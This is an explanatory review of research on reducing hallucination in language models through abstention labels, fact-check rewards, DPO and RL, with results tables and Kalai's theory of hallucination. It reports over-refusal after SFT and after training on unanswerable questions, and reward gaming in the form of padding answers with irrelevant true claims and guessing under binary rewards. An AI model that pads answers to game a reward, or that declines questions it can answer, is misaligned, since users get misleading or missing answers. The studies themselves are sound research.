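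The outcome depends heavily on the model and the labels. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also used R-Tuning as a baseline, with 656 training questions and a very lenient rule that counted a question as unknown only if all 256 attempts at it failed. The models were tested on AbstentionBench, which includes questions with false premises, questions with missing details and questions nobody can answer. With Qwen3 8B, R-Tuning had the best balance of justified and missed abstentions on two of the datasets, ahead of the RL methods. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it was the weakest method. Pan and colleagues attribute the difference to how well each model follows instructions, but they trained each model only once, so chance may have contributed.

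The evidence therefore supports the complaint that SFT on these labels causes over-refusal, sometimes on a very large scale. Gao and colleagues found that RL with a fixed three-way reward also made models decline to answer too often, so the problem doesn't appear to be unique to SFT.

### Labels from another model, or from before training

Making new labels for each model takes a lot of work, so it would be convenient to reuse them. Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on labels made from the answers of two other models of the same size. The model declined 43% of the questions it could answer correctly when trained on its own labels, 61% with Mistral's and 81% with Baichuan 2's. Truthful replies fell from 74.8% with its own labels to 69.0% with Mistral's and 61.9% with Baichuan 2's.

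This comparison combines two effects, because the other models' labels also contained more "I don't know". A model that learned only how often to abstain would also have become more cautious. Kang and colleagues separated the two effects with a control that placed the labels at random, which confirmed that the labels have to fall on the right questions. Two models may know many of the same common facts, in which case labels borrowed from one would be partly right for the other.

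Labels based on a model's own answers before training can also become outdated as its ability changes, as Gao and colleagues argue. Results in *R-Tuning* suggest that the problem can be large. The pretrained LLaMA 13B, whose attempts determined the labels, got 42% of the ParaRel questions right on the training relations. After ordinary SFT it got 67% right. The model trained on "I don't know" labels answered 44%, close to the pretrained model's accuracy and far below the fine-tuned model's. Some of the gain from SFT may have come from learning what kind of answer each relation calls for, but the labels still marked those questions as unknown.

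Models that have already had instruction training seem to change less. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered 38.7% of Natural Questions correctly when prompted and 40.0% after ordinary SFT. The model may have gained some correct answers and lost others, but the totals give little sign that labels of what it knew had become outdated. RL with a binary reward raised accuracy to 56.3%, so labels made before that training would be wrong for many questions. The risk of outdated labels is therefore modest in a short SFT stage, but more serious if developers keep the old labels through long training.

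The knowledge boundary can also shrink if a model forgets facts during long training, as in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments. Labels made beforehand then still train the model to answer questions about those facts. To measure the harm from outdated labels, researchers would have to update the labels partway through SFT and change nothing else. Comparing R-Tuning with the method in *KARL*, which re-estimates the knowledge boundary at each step, does not isolate this harm, because that method also replaces SFT with RL.

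### Stock phrases

Another complaint is that SFT teaches a model to repeat a refusal without teaching it when to refuse. The wording of a refusal can also introduce a false claim. The *R-Tuning* variant drew on sixteen phrases, including "There is much debate" and "It is impossible to know". When the researchers asked the trained model where Hippolyte Le Bas died, it replied that it was impossible to know. He died in Paris, so the model had still made something up, though it was now a claim about human knowledge instead of a place. Developers can avoid this by writing refusals that refer only to the model, as Cheng and colleagues did with "beyond the scope of my knowledge".

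Fixed phrases also affect the measured scores. Cheng and colleagues detected abstention by searching for their own wording. After DPO alone, the model sometimes could not reproduce that wording accurately, and it scored 66.1%. When they added a small SFT term that reinforced the preferred replies, the score rose to 77.9%. Some of this improvement may have come from reproducing the phrase more accurately rather than from better judgement about when to abstain.

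There is fair evidence that models learn more than the phrase. The Llama model that Gao and colleagues trained with R-Tuning declined 57% of Natural Questions but only 36% of TriviaQA, which was easier for it and which it had not trained on. Zhang and colleagues report that their models refused nearly all questions about invented concepts, such as the lifespan of a creature called a Leogoteo. That result is less informative because the test sets contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly.

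The rule does not transfer reliably to a new question format, so the models do not seem to have learned a general way to tell what they know. After training on open TriviaQA questions, the version by Yang and colleagues with one demonstration per attempt declined only 10% of the multiple-choice questions that it could not answer. The Llama model in the *KARL* experiment declined too often instead, refusing 88% of multiple-choice questions.

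Yang and colleagues tried to correct this by adding just 284 multiple-choice questions to their 8,000 training examples. The model then declined 79% of the multiple-choice questions it could not answer, but also 45% of those it had got right before, and its accuracy fell from 50% to 34%. The small addition was enough to make the model abstain in the new format, but not to make it choose reliably which questions to decline.

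### What the labels contribute

Yang and colleagues ran a control that is directly relevant to Goldberg's case against SFT. They kept the model, questions and training objective from their 1/10 cut-off version, but replaced every "I don't know" in the demonstrations with the reference answer. The control model declined none of the unanswerable questions, which were about papers from 2023, and its accuracy on the easy questions fell to 87.7%. The model trained with "I don't know" declined 34% of the unanswerable questions and kept an accuracy of 95.9% on the easy ones.

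Only the demonstrations differed, so imitation alone does not make a model guess. SFT can discourage fabrication if its labels are based on what the model itself got right and wrong. Those labels use the same information as a three-way reward, because someone has checked the model's answers against the truth and ranked admitting ignorance above making an error. In SFT, the labels are fixed before training starts, and the model has to generalise from them to questions nobody has graded.

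## Rewarding factual accuracy in long answers

A single "I don't know" is a poor label for a request to write a biography. The model may know what the person did for a living but not when they were born, so a suitable demonstration would have to include the profession and leave out the date. Kang and colleagues note that such demonstrations can be expensive to collect. Scoring text the model has already written is easier, because the scorer only has to check the claims in it. From 2023, several groups trained models on such scores. Accuracy generally improved, but some methods made the answers less helpful.

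### From claims to a score

Much of this work uses FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023). One language model splits an answer into atomic claims and another checks each claim against Wikipedia. The share of supported claims is an automatic estimate of claim-level precision. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a generated biography that says the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951 and that he was born in Paris. He was born in Paris in 1955, so those two claims score 50%.

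Professional fact-checkers needed about nine minutes per biography, and checking 505 of them cost about $2,000, so human checking is impractical for training. Automatic checking makes mistakes, such as counting a true claim as wrong because Wikipedia doesn't mention it. VeriScore, a later procedure, searches the web instead and is designed to extract only claims that a search could confirm.

Precision, the share of an answer's claims that are correct, is a risky reward because it favours short answers. If F of an answer's T claims are correct, adding a claim that is right with probability p raises the expected precision only when p is greater than F/T. Adding a claim that is 85% likely to be true to a biography with nine correct claims out of ten would therefore lower its expected precision. A model can maximise expected precision by stating only the one fact it is surest of.

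Kang and colleagues instead gave +2 points for each true claim and −3 for each false one. As in their short-answer experiments, adding a claim raises the expected score whenever p is above 60%, regardless of the rest of the answer. This removes the incentive to stop early, but a model can now gain two points for each obvious truth it adds, even if nobody asked for it.

### Preferring the more accurate answer

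Tian and colleagues avoided some of the difficulty of designing a reward by comparing answers to the same prompt. They sampled ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people from Llama 1 7B, scored them, and formed preference pairs favouring the higher-scoring biography. They did the same with six answers to each of 900 medical questions. They then trained Llama 1 7B and Llama 2 7B with SFT on all the samples, followed by DPO on the pairs.

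One set of pairs used FActScore, and another used the model's own confidence. To measure confidence, the researchers had GPT-3.5 turn each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?". They then sampled 20 answers from Llama 1 7B and used the share that matched the most common answer as the score. Like the entropy labels in *R-Tuning*, this score requires no reference text.

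The table shows the average number of claims per answer for Llama 2 7B. Llama 2 Chat is the version Meta trained with RLHF as a general assistant.

| Method | Biographies, correct | Biographies, wrong | Error rate | Medical, correct | Medical, wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.2 | 5.2 | 29.9% | 11.8 | 6.8 | 36.5% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 19.0 | 6.4 | 25.2% | 9.6 | 5.5 | 36.4% |
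| DPO, fact checks | 17.1 | 2.0 | 10.5% | 12.5 | 3.5 | 21.7% |
| DPO, model's confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 15.4% | 11.4 | 4.8 | 29.6% |

DPO with fact checks had an error rate 58% lower than Llama 2 Chat's on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions. This comparison favours DPO because the researchers had trained their model on exactly these two tasks. Applying the same DPO stage to Llama 2 Chat reduced its error rate from 25.2% to 16.9% on biographies and from 36.4% to 31.8% on medical questions. DPO's advantage over SFT includes the benefit of having fact checks at all, because the SFT model imitated inaccurate samples as well as accurate ones.

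Training on the model's confidence was less reliable than training on fact checks. With Llama 1 on medical questions, it slightly increased wrong claims, from 6.3 to 6.9 per answer.

The gains from fact checks don't seem to be an artefact of the scorer. Tian and colleagues hired people to count the errors in Llama 1's biographies, and by their count accuracy rose from 58% after SFT to 85% after DPO. The DPO model's text was also less conversational than the SFT model's in 31 of 40 comparisons, according to GPT-4.

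A preference between whole answers also gives a crude signal about individual claims. If a biography with 16 correct claims out of 20 is preferred to one with 12 out of 20, DPO raises the probability of four false claims and lowers the probability of twelve true ones. *Mask-DPO* (2025) instead judges each sentence, so the model learns only from the correct sentences in the preferred answer and the incorrect ones in the rejected answer.

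### Whose facts the model learns

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *FLAME* that more accurate training text can produce a less accurate model. They had Llama 2 7B write biographies with and without retrieved documents, then trained copies of the model on those biographies.

| Llama 2 7B | Precision | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Pretrained, with retrieved documents | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
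| SFT on its own unaided text | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on text written with documents | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, own text ranked by FActScore | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, text written with documents preferred to own | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The model wrote much more accurate biographies when it could read the documents. A model trained to imitate those biographies without the documents did worse than one trained on its own unaided text. This fits Gekhman and colleagues' results, since the documents had supplied facts the model didn't know. DPO made the problem much worse when the preferred text was consistently the text written with documents. Training a model to prefer the better of two answers doesn't help if it lacks the knowledge that made that answer better.

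Lin and colleagues then applied this to general instruction training with Llama 2 70B. The pretrained model, prompted with examples, had a precision of 53.1% on biographies, which fell to 44.7% after SFT on 3,200 human-written answers. They then replaced the human answers to fact-seeking instructions with answers the pretrained model had written, and kept human answers for the rest. Precision rose to 49.5%. Wrong claims fell from 26.8 to 19.5 per biography, while correct ones fell only from 21.1 to 19.9. Replacing all the human answers made the model slightly worse at following instructions, so the human demonstrations were still useful where facts mattered less.

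The DPO stage had a similar problem. Training on pairs ranked only for helpfulness made answers longer, and wrong claims per biography rose from 26.8 to 35.0. The researchers therefore added pairs ranked by fact checks, leaving out pairs whose answers differed greatly in helpfulness. The next table shows precision on biographies and on two sets of more varied factual requests, Alpaca Fact and FAVA.

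| Demonstrations for factual requests | Preference pairs | Biographies | Alpaca Fact | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Helpfulness | 42.3% | 41.6% | 52.9% |
| Model's own | Helpfulness | 46.3% | 43.9% | 55.0% |
| Human | Helpfulness and accuracy | 44.9% | 45.0% | 56.4% |
| Model's own | Helpfulness and accuracy | 47.9% | 48.7% | 58.9% |

Changing the demonstrations helped more on biographies, and changing the preference pairs helped more on the other two sets. Doing both gave the best results on all three sets, without making the answers less helpful overall. But the final model still averaged 28.5 wrong claims per biography, against 25.9 correct ones.

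### Reward models that score low when unsure

DPO can use a slow fact-checker because its training answers are fixed and need scoring only once. On-policy RL needs a score for every new sample, and Kang and colleagues considered FActScore too slow and expensive for that, so they trained a reward model to predict its scores. But a reward model can also lack knowledge, and if it gives an invented claim a high score, RL trains the language model to invent more.

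The researchers trained a standard Llama 2 7B reward model on answers written by GPT-3.5 and scored by FActScore. GPT-3.5 has different knowledge from Llama 2, so some of its answers could contain correct claims that Llama 2 had no way to verify. The reward model then learned to give unfamiliar claims high scores, whether or not they were true.

The researchers trained a second reward model, which they call conservative, on answers sampled from Llama 2 7B itself. Llama 2's answers on unfamiliar subjects are mostly wrong, so unfamiliar claims in this training set mostly had low scores. The reward model therefore learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores. The researchers had already found the same effect in supervised fine-tuning.

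They ran PPO with each reward model, starting from a model trained on human-written biographies or plot summaries.

| Share of claims that were true | SFT | RL, standard reward model | RL, conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Plots of films and books | 45% | 54% | 80% |

The two RL models made about the same number of true claims, so the difference came from making fewer false ones. Asked about the show *Sam and Friends*, the SFT model described a small yellow dog living with a boy called Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative reward described a series of short films featuring puppets. This answer is vaguer but much closer to the truth, since *Sam and Friends* was a television puppet show.

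Caution may not explain the whole improvement. The conservative reward model was trained on text by Llama 2 and then scored text by another version of Llama 2. The standard reward model was trained on text by GPT-3.5, so some of its errors may have come from unfamiliar style rather than unfamiliar facts.

### Short answers and padding

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, made direct fact-checking fast enough for on-policy RL. With 32 high-end processors, their version of VeriScore took less than five seconds per answer, down from two minutes. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to reason before answering, and used the reward

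R = F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·W.

As before, F is the number of correct claims and T the total. W is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control how much detail and relevance count.

The researchers included relevance because, in early runs, they saw correct facts that did not answer the question. When they asked one model who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

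Three hypothetical answers to the same question show how the terms interact. The focused answer makes 20 relevant claims, 16 of them correct. The short answer makes five relevant claims, all correct. The padded answer repeats the focused answer and adds ten true but irrelevant claims. Suppose that, of the three, the judge prefers only the focused answer to the original model's answer.

| Reward | Short | Focused | Padded |
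|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.833 | 0.762 | 0.839 |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 0.851 | 0.790 | 0.872 |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 0.833 | 0.862 | 0.839 |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 0.851 | 0.890 | 0.872 |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 1.013 | 1.145 | 1.168 |

The focused answer ranks last when the reward measures only precision. Adding a bonus for detail increases the padded answer's lead over it, because irrelevant but true statements raise both precision and the bonus. Adding the relevance term ranks the focused answer first, but a larger bonus for detail puts the padded answer back ahead of it.

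Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found a similar pattern. They ran SFT before DPO and before each RL run. The last column of their table of averages over six benchmarks shows the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Training | Precision | Correct claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
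| DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| RL, precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| RL, precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| RL, precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| RL, all three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| RL, all three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding detail as well as precision produced the highest precision of any run but the least popular answers. The researchers found that the model had added correct but general statements with little bearing on the question. The relevance term largely prevented this, and the model they present as their main result was trained without the bonus for detail.

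Rewarding precision alone did not make the answers less detailed, although by the simple argument it should have. One reason may be the 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. An answer with one claim, which is correct, scores 0.5, while an answer with ten claims, all correct, scores 0.91, so very short answers lose some of their advantage.

To control padding more directly, *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a penalty for excessive length and a separate reward model for general quality.

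### The same fact-checker with three training methods

In the last table, SFT trained the model to imitate the most precise of ten sampled answers to each prompt. This raised precision by 10.9 points, but the number of correct claims fell by a quarter. DPO and RL both reached a precision of about 68% with more correct claims than the original model.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues emphasise that RL's answers were preferred more often than DPO's (54.4% against 37.8%). But they ranked the DPO pairs by precision, without the relevance term, so it is fairer to compare DPO with RL trained on precision alone, whose answers were preferred in 43.5% of cases. About two-thirds of the original gap therefore came from the different reward. RL still had an advantage over DPO of about two points in precision and four correct claims per answer. The study had no human evaluation, and the final test used the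 same fact-checking procedure as training, although with different models.

In a separate comparison, *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) found a larger difference between the methods. They trained Qwen3 8B, a reasoning model, with SFT, DPO and RL, using VeriScore for all three. In SFT the model imitated the most accurate of eight samples, DPO used pairs with the largest difference in accuracy, and RL used VeriScore as the reward. The share of wrong claims in biographies was 76.2% before training, 75.3% after SFT, 66.9% after DPO and 51.7% after RL.

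The researchers attribute the weak results of SFT and DPO to their fixed datasets. Even the best of eight samples often contained errors, and SFT reinforced those along with the correct claims. On-policy RL kept scoring new answers as the model improved, but it also caused the largest drop on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness. The score fell from 54.7 to 42.2 with RL on VeriScore, but only to 53.0 with DPO.

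### Rewarding only answers without detected errors

Chen, Asai and colleagues proposed a simpler reward to avoid this damage. A verifier model compares the whole answer with retrieved web pages, and the reward is 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. Adding correct statements to an answer that contains an error therefore does not increase the reward.

| Qwen3 8B | Wrong claims, biographies | AlpacaEval |
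|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.2% | 54.7 |
| RL, VeriScore | 51.7% | 42.2 |
| RL, no contradiction | 45.8% | 53.9 |

The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before training and 8.6 after). Wrong claims therefore fell from about 21 to 5 per biography.

Unlike the usual binary reward, this one gives "I don't know" a score of 1, because it contradicts nothing. An answer with probability p of being correct earns p on average, so always abstaining would maximise this reward if it were used alone. Long answers are especially risky. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with 30 claims has a 21% chance of earning the reward, compared with 49% for one with 14.

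The KL penalty stops the model from abstaining on everything. In the exact solution of the penalised objective, wrong answers become much less likely, while correct answers and abstentions keep their original odds relative to each other. With a small β, a model that started with 60% correct answers, 39% wrong ones and 1% abstentions would end with about 98% correct answers. Real training can't separate right answers from wrong ones this cleanly on new questions, but on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, wrong answers still fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, while correct ones fell only from about 20% to 18%.

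The method depends on choosing the right KL penalty. In one set of runs, a weight of 0.001 led to very short, uninformative answers, and 0.003 prevented this. Yet the researchers used 0.001 for their main 8B model, so the right value probably varies between models. They also stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any general test. The VeriScore model they report had lost 23% on AlpacaEval, so they may not have applied this rule consistently.

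Finding no contradiction is also weaker evidence of accuracy than finding support, because an invented detail that none of the web pages mentions would earn the full reward. The researchers collected those pages before training by searching for the text of an existing reply to each prompt. The improvement held up in a stricter final evaluation, which counted a claim as correct only if the retrieved evidence supported it.

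### Rewards from a model's internal activity

Fact-checking every sample with a large model is expensive. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, replaced most of that checking with probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. They trained the probes on activity from Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, using labels from the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had searched the web to check claims. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while the researchers estimate that using Gemini directly would have cost about $344,000.

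As the model writes, one probe finds factual claims and another estimates how likely each claim is to be false. When that estimate is high enough, the model receives the claim again in a separate context and keeps, retracts or corrects it. During RL, two further probes reward successful retractions and corrections. These probes read the activity of a frozen copy of the original model, which makes it harder for the model in training to learn to evade them.

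The main result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations compared with the original model. This figure describes the whole system in use, with the model writing 32 versions of each retraction or correction and the probes selecting the best. Prasad and colleagues divide the reduction into three parts:

- 10 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place.
- 35 points came from inserting retractions and corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.
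- 13 points came from retractions and corrections that dealt with the false claims themselves.

The reduction was only slightly smaller without choosing the best of 32, mostly because the retractions and corrections were worse. The probes and insertions matter much more. The original model, with no RL, achieved a reduction of about 31% with the same monitoring and its corrections inserted. RL therefore accounts for at most about 27 points of the full system's 58% reduction.

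When the researchers chose the best of 256 using Gemma's written grades of its own retractions and corrections instead of the probes, the success rate was nearly 15 points lower. This agrees with the earlier evidence that a model's internal activity can contain a better estimate of the truth than its answers do.

The monitoring probes caught only 56% of the trained model's false claims, and the model properly handled 58% of those. Gemini supplied the labels for both training and evaluation, so any consistent mistakes it makes would affect both, although the researchers also checked samples by hand. A developer who used the trained model without probes or inserted corrections would get the 10% reduction, with almost the same number of claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6).

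## Reinforcement learning that scores only right answers

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, reasoning models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI trains such models with large-scale RL. The system card, which reports the models' safety tests, compares both with o1, an earlier reasoning model, on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about people (OpenAI, 2025). The last column of the table is the remainder after subtracting both published rates from 100%, assuming that they are shares of all questions, as the SimpleQA totals suggest.

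| Test | Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% |

OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do badly because smaller models know less. The result for o3 was more surprising, since it gave more correct answers than o1 on PersonQA but hallucinated twice as often. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both right and wrong, and called for more research into the cause. If the models abstained on all the remaining questions, o3 answered 29 more questions per 100 than o1, with 12 more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones. The share of answers that were correct fell from 75% to 64%.

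Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, doubted that this deserved dozens of headlines. He noted that PersonQA is an internal test and that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had shared no further details. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of RL, because OpenAI had trained o1 with RL too. But the pattern is what one would expect from a reward that counts only correct answers.

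### What a zero for "I don't know" teaches

Developers often train reasoning models on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer and give a binary reward. Wrong answers are then not penalised, so if a model has any chance of being right, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

Suppose GRPO samples eight replies to the birthday question, of which one is correct, three are wrong and four are "I don't know". The average binary reward is 0.125. The correct reply scores 0.875 above the average and the other seven score 0.125 below it, so training discourages each "I don't know" as strongly as each wrong date. With a reward of +1 for a correct date, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong date, the average would be −0.25. Each "I don't know" would score 0.25 above that average and each wrong date 0.75 below it.

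If none of the eight replies is correct, they all get a binary reward of zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A binary reward therefore doesn't directly train a model to invent birthdays that it has no chance of getting right. The model learns to answer from questions that it sometimes gets right, and this causes fabrication only if the model carries the habit over to questions that it can't get right.

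### Refusals before and after training on mathematics

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how far it spreads. They used PPO to train four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 problems from mathematics competitions. An instruction with each problem told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on three sets of questions that have no answer:

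- 600 word problems that people had marked as unanswerable
- 246 competition problems that the researchers had made unanswerable, for instance by removing a key fact
- 1,032 factual questions, such as where all aliens are located

Refusals fell in all four models on all three sets. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, for example, refused 30% of the word problems before RL and 8% afterwards. Nine of the twelve refusal rates after RL were 2% or lower.

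In one altered problem, somebody has erased one of the consecutive numbers on a blackboard. The problem gives the average of the remaining numbers but leaves out information needed to find the erased one. After ordinary RL, a model assumed without basis that there had been 18 numbers and answered 37.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which "I don't know" earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0. The rewards for the other problems stayed the same. The table compares ordinary RL with RL on this mixture.

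| Model | Word problems refused | Factual questions refused | Grade-school problems solved | Competition problems solved (AMC 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% to 81% | 1% to 94% | 90% to 88% | 55% to 47% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8% to 85% | 9% to 99% | 90% to 85% | 57% to 50% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% to 4% | 16% to 35% | 80% to 80% | 57% to 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% to 79% | 1% to 70% | 83% to 79% | 15% to 12% |

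The three larger models ended up far more cautious than they had been before RL. The smallest needed a larger share of unanswerable questions in its training data, and refused about 90% of such questions when the share was 30%. A share of 1% had little effect on any model. At 50%, average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama, but hardly changed for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct.

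A short calculation suggests why accuracy suffers. Let q be the probability, as far as the model can tell, that a problem is unanswerable, and let p be its chance of solving the problem if there is an answer. Abstaining earns q on average and answering earns (1 − q)·p, so abstaining is better when

p < q/(1 − q).

At q = 0.1, the model does best to decline any problem it has less than an 11% chance of solving. At q = 0.5, it does best to decline everything it isn't certain to solve. A model that can recognise unanswerable problems will avoid most of this loss, but one that can't will give up on hard problems that have answers. Faulty training problems may have added to the loss. OpenAI's o3-mini made the alterations, and two of the researchers judged only 87% of a sample to be correct.

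Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge, because training on mathematics also changed how they handled factual questions. Their test can't establish this, because every factual question in it was unanswerable, so a model that had learned to refuse all factual questions would have scored 100%. They did not measure how often the models refused ordinary factual questions, such as what the capital of France is. An unanswerable question also differs from one about a birthday the model has never seen, which has an answer that somebody else may know.

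The finding that ordinary RL reduces refusals is better supported, because it comes from comparing the same models before and after training. The exact size of the reduction is less certain, because Shi and colleagues counted only the phrase "I don't know" in the final-answer box. A model that pointed out the missing information in other words got no credit.

### Abstention after each stage of training

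*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of questions. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright, such as those with false premises or missing details. In one, a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight. The researchers counted a caveat or a request for clarification as abstention. They used a language model to judge the replies, and its judgements agreed with human ones 88% of the time.

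Their most direct evidence on RL comes from Tülu 3, a series of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The stages were SFT, then DPO, then RL with automatically checked rewards on mathematics and instruction-following. SFT and DPO made the models abstain on more unanswerable questions in most categories, while RL made them abstain on fewer. The results were consistent in a larger, 70-billion-parameter version.

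SFT did harm too, sharply reducing abstention on questions that lacked necessary context. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest this was because the training data contained too few such questions. The comparison shows what RL did to a model that had already been through SFT and DPO, but not what further SFT would have done instead.

In the benchmark's best-known result, two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary chat models they came from. The developers of both models had used SFT on reasoning written by other models. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B, for example, learned from the output of DeepSeek R1, which had itself been through RL. People often cite the drop as evidence against RL, but it is better evidence that imitation can pass on a habit of always reaching an answer.

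Kirichenko and colleagues also varied how long these models could reason. With s1.1, the other reasoning model, a longer limit raised accuracy on solvable problems, while abstention on unsolvable ones stayed the same or fell. Doubt often appeared in the chains of thought but not in the final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones.

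This is consistent with the earlier evidence that models have a usable signal of what they know. Training may leave that signal in place but weaken its effect on the decision to answer. If so, some abstention should be fairly easy to restore. A system prompt that described when not to answer did increase abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models, with no significant increase in unwarranted abstentions.

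### Why pretraining produces errors on facts seen once

A reward that favours guessing would do less harm if pretrained models had few wrong answers to give. Kalai and colleagues explain why they have many, by relating the generation of text to an easier task. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training data and half are random errors, and the task is to label each as valid or not. Any language model can take this test if it labels a statement valid whenever it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

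error rate ≥ 2·(mislabelling rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The error rate is how often the model generates errors, and |V| is the number of valid statements. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it labels valid and their actual share of the training data. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a large δ means that scaling those probabilities up or down would fit the data better, and training would already have done that.

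No pattern separates true birthdays from false ones, so a model can do little better than chance at labelling as true or false the birthdays it has never seen. A mislabelling rate near one half implies an error rate near 100% when the model generates those birthdays itself.

To estimate how many birthdays are unseen, Kalai and colleagues use a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of items that have appeared exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be new. The share of birthdays seen once therefore estimates how many further questions will concern people whose birthday doesn't appear in the training data at all. The full bound, which holds with 99% probability, is

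error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6·ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of statements seen once and N is the number of statements. With s = 20% and a million statements, the guaranteed error rate is only about 8%, before subtracting δ. With 100 million it is 18%. The simple rule that the error rate is at least the share seen once is therefore an approximation for very large datasets.

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier version, without questions or the option of abstaining, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. The newer version allows both but still assumes that the correct answers are random and that each fact can be written in only one way. Errors in the training data would make hallucination worse.

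The theorem applies to models that closely fit their training text, and it does not make fabrication inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never fabricate, but it would model ordinary text poorly. Later training could in principle move a language model in that direction, so they ask why it hasn't.

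### Why the usual tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues answer that developers judge models on tests with binary scoring, which favour guessing for the same reason that a binary reward does. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used binary scoring and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a 10-point scale, but its guidelines may rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a fabrication. A separate test for hallucination has little influence if all the main tests reward guessing.

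In a post on OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues use SimpleQA results for o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, a later small reasoning model, to illustrate the problem. The post's o4-mini figures differ slightly from those in the April system card.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Precision | Correct minus incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% | −51% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% | −4% |

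o4-mini would rank first by correct answers, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as the newer model. Per 100 questions, the newer model gave 2 fewer correct answers and 49 fewer wrong ones. It did not need more knowledge to do this. As Kalai and colleagues observe, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, whereas a model with some knowledge has to estimate whether it has enough to answer.

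The two models may differ in many ways, and Kalai and colleagues don't describe what changed in training, so the table can't show which method reduced the errors. It does show that a reasoning model can guess less often than o4-mini. OpenAI trains its reasoning models with RL, so the use of RL alone can't explain why o4-mini guesses so often.

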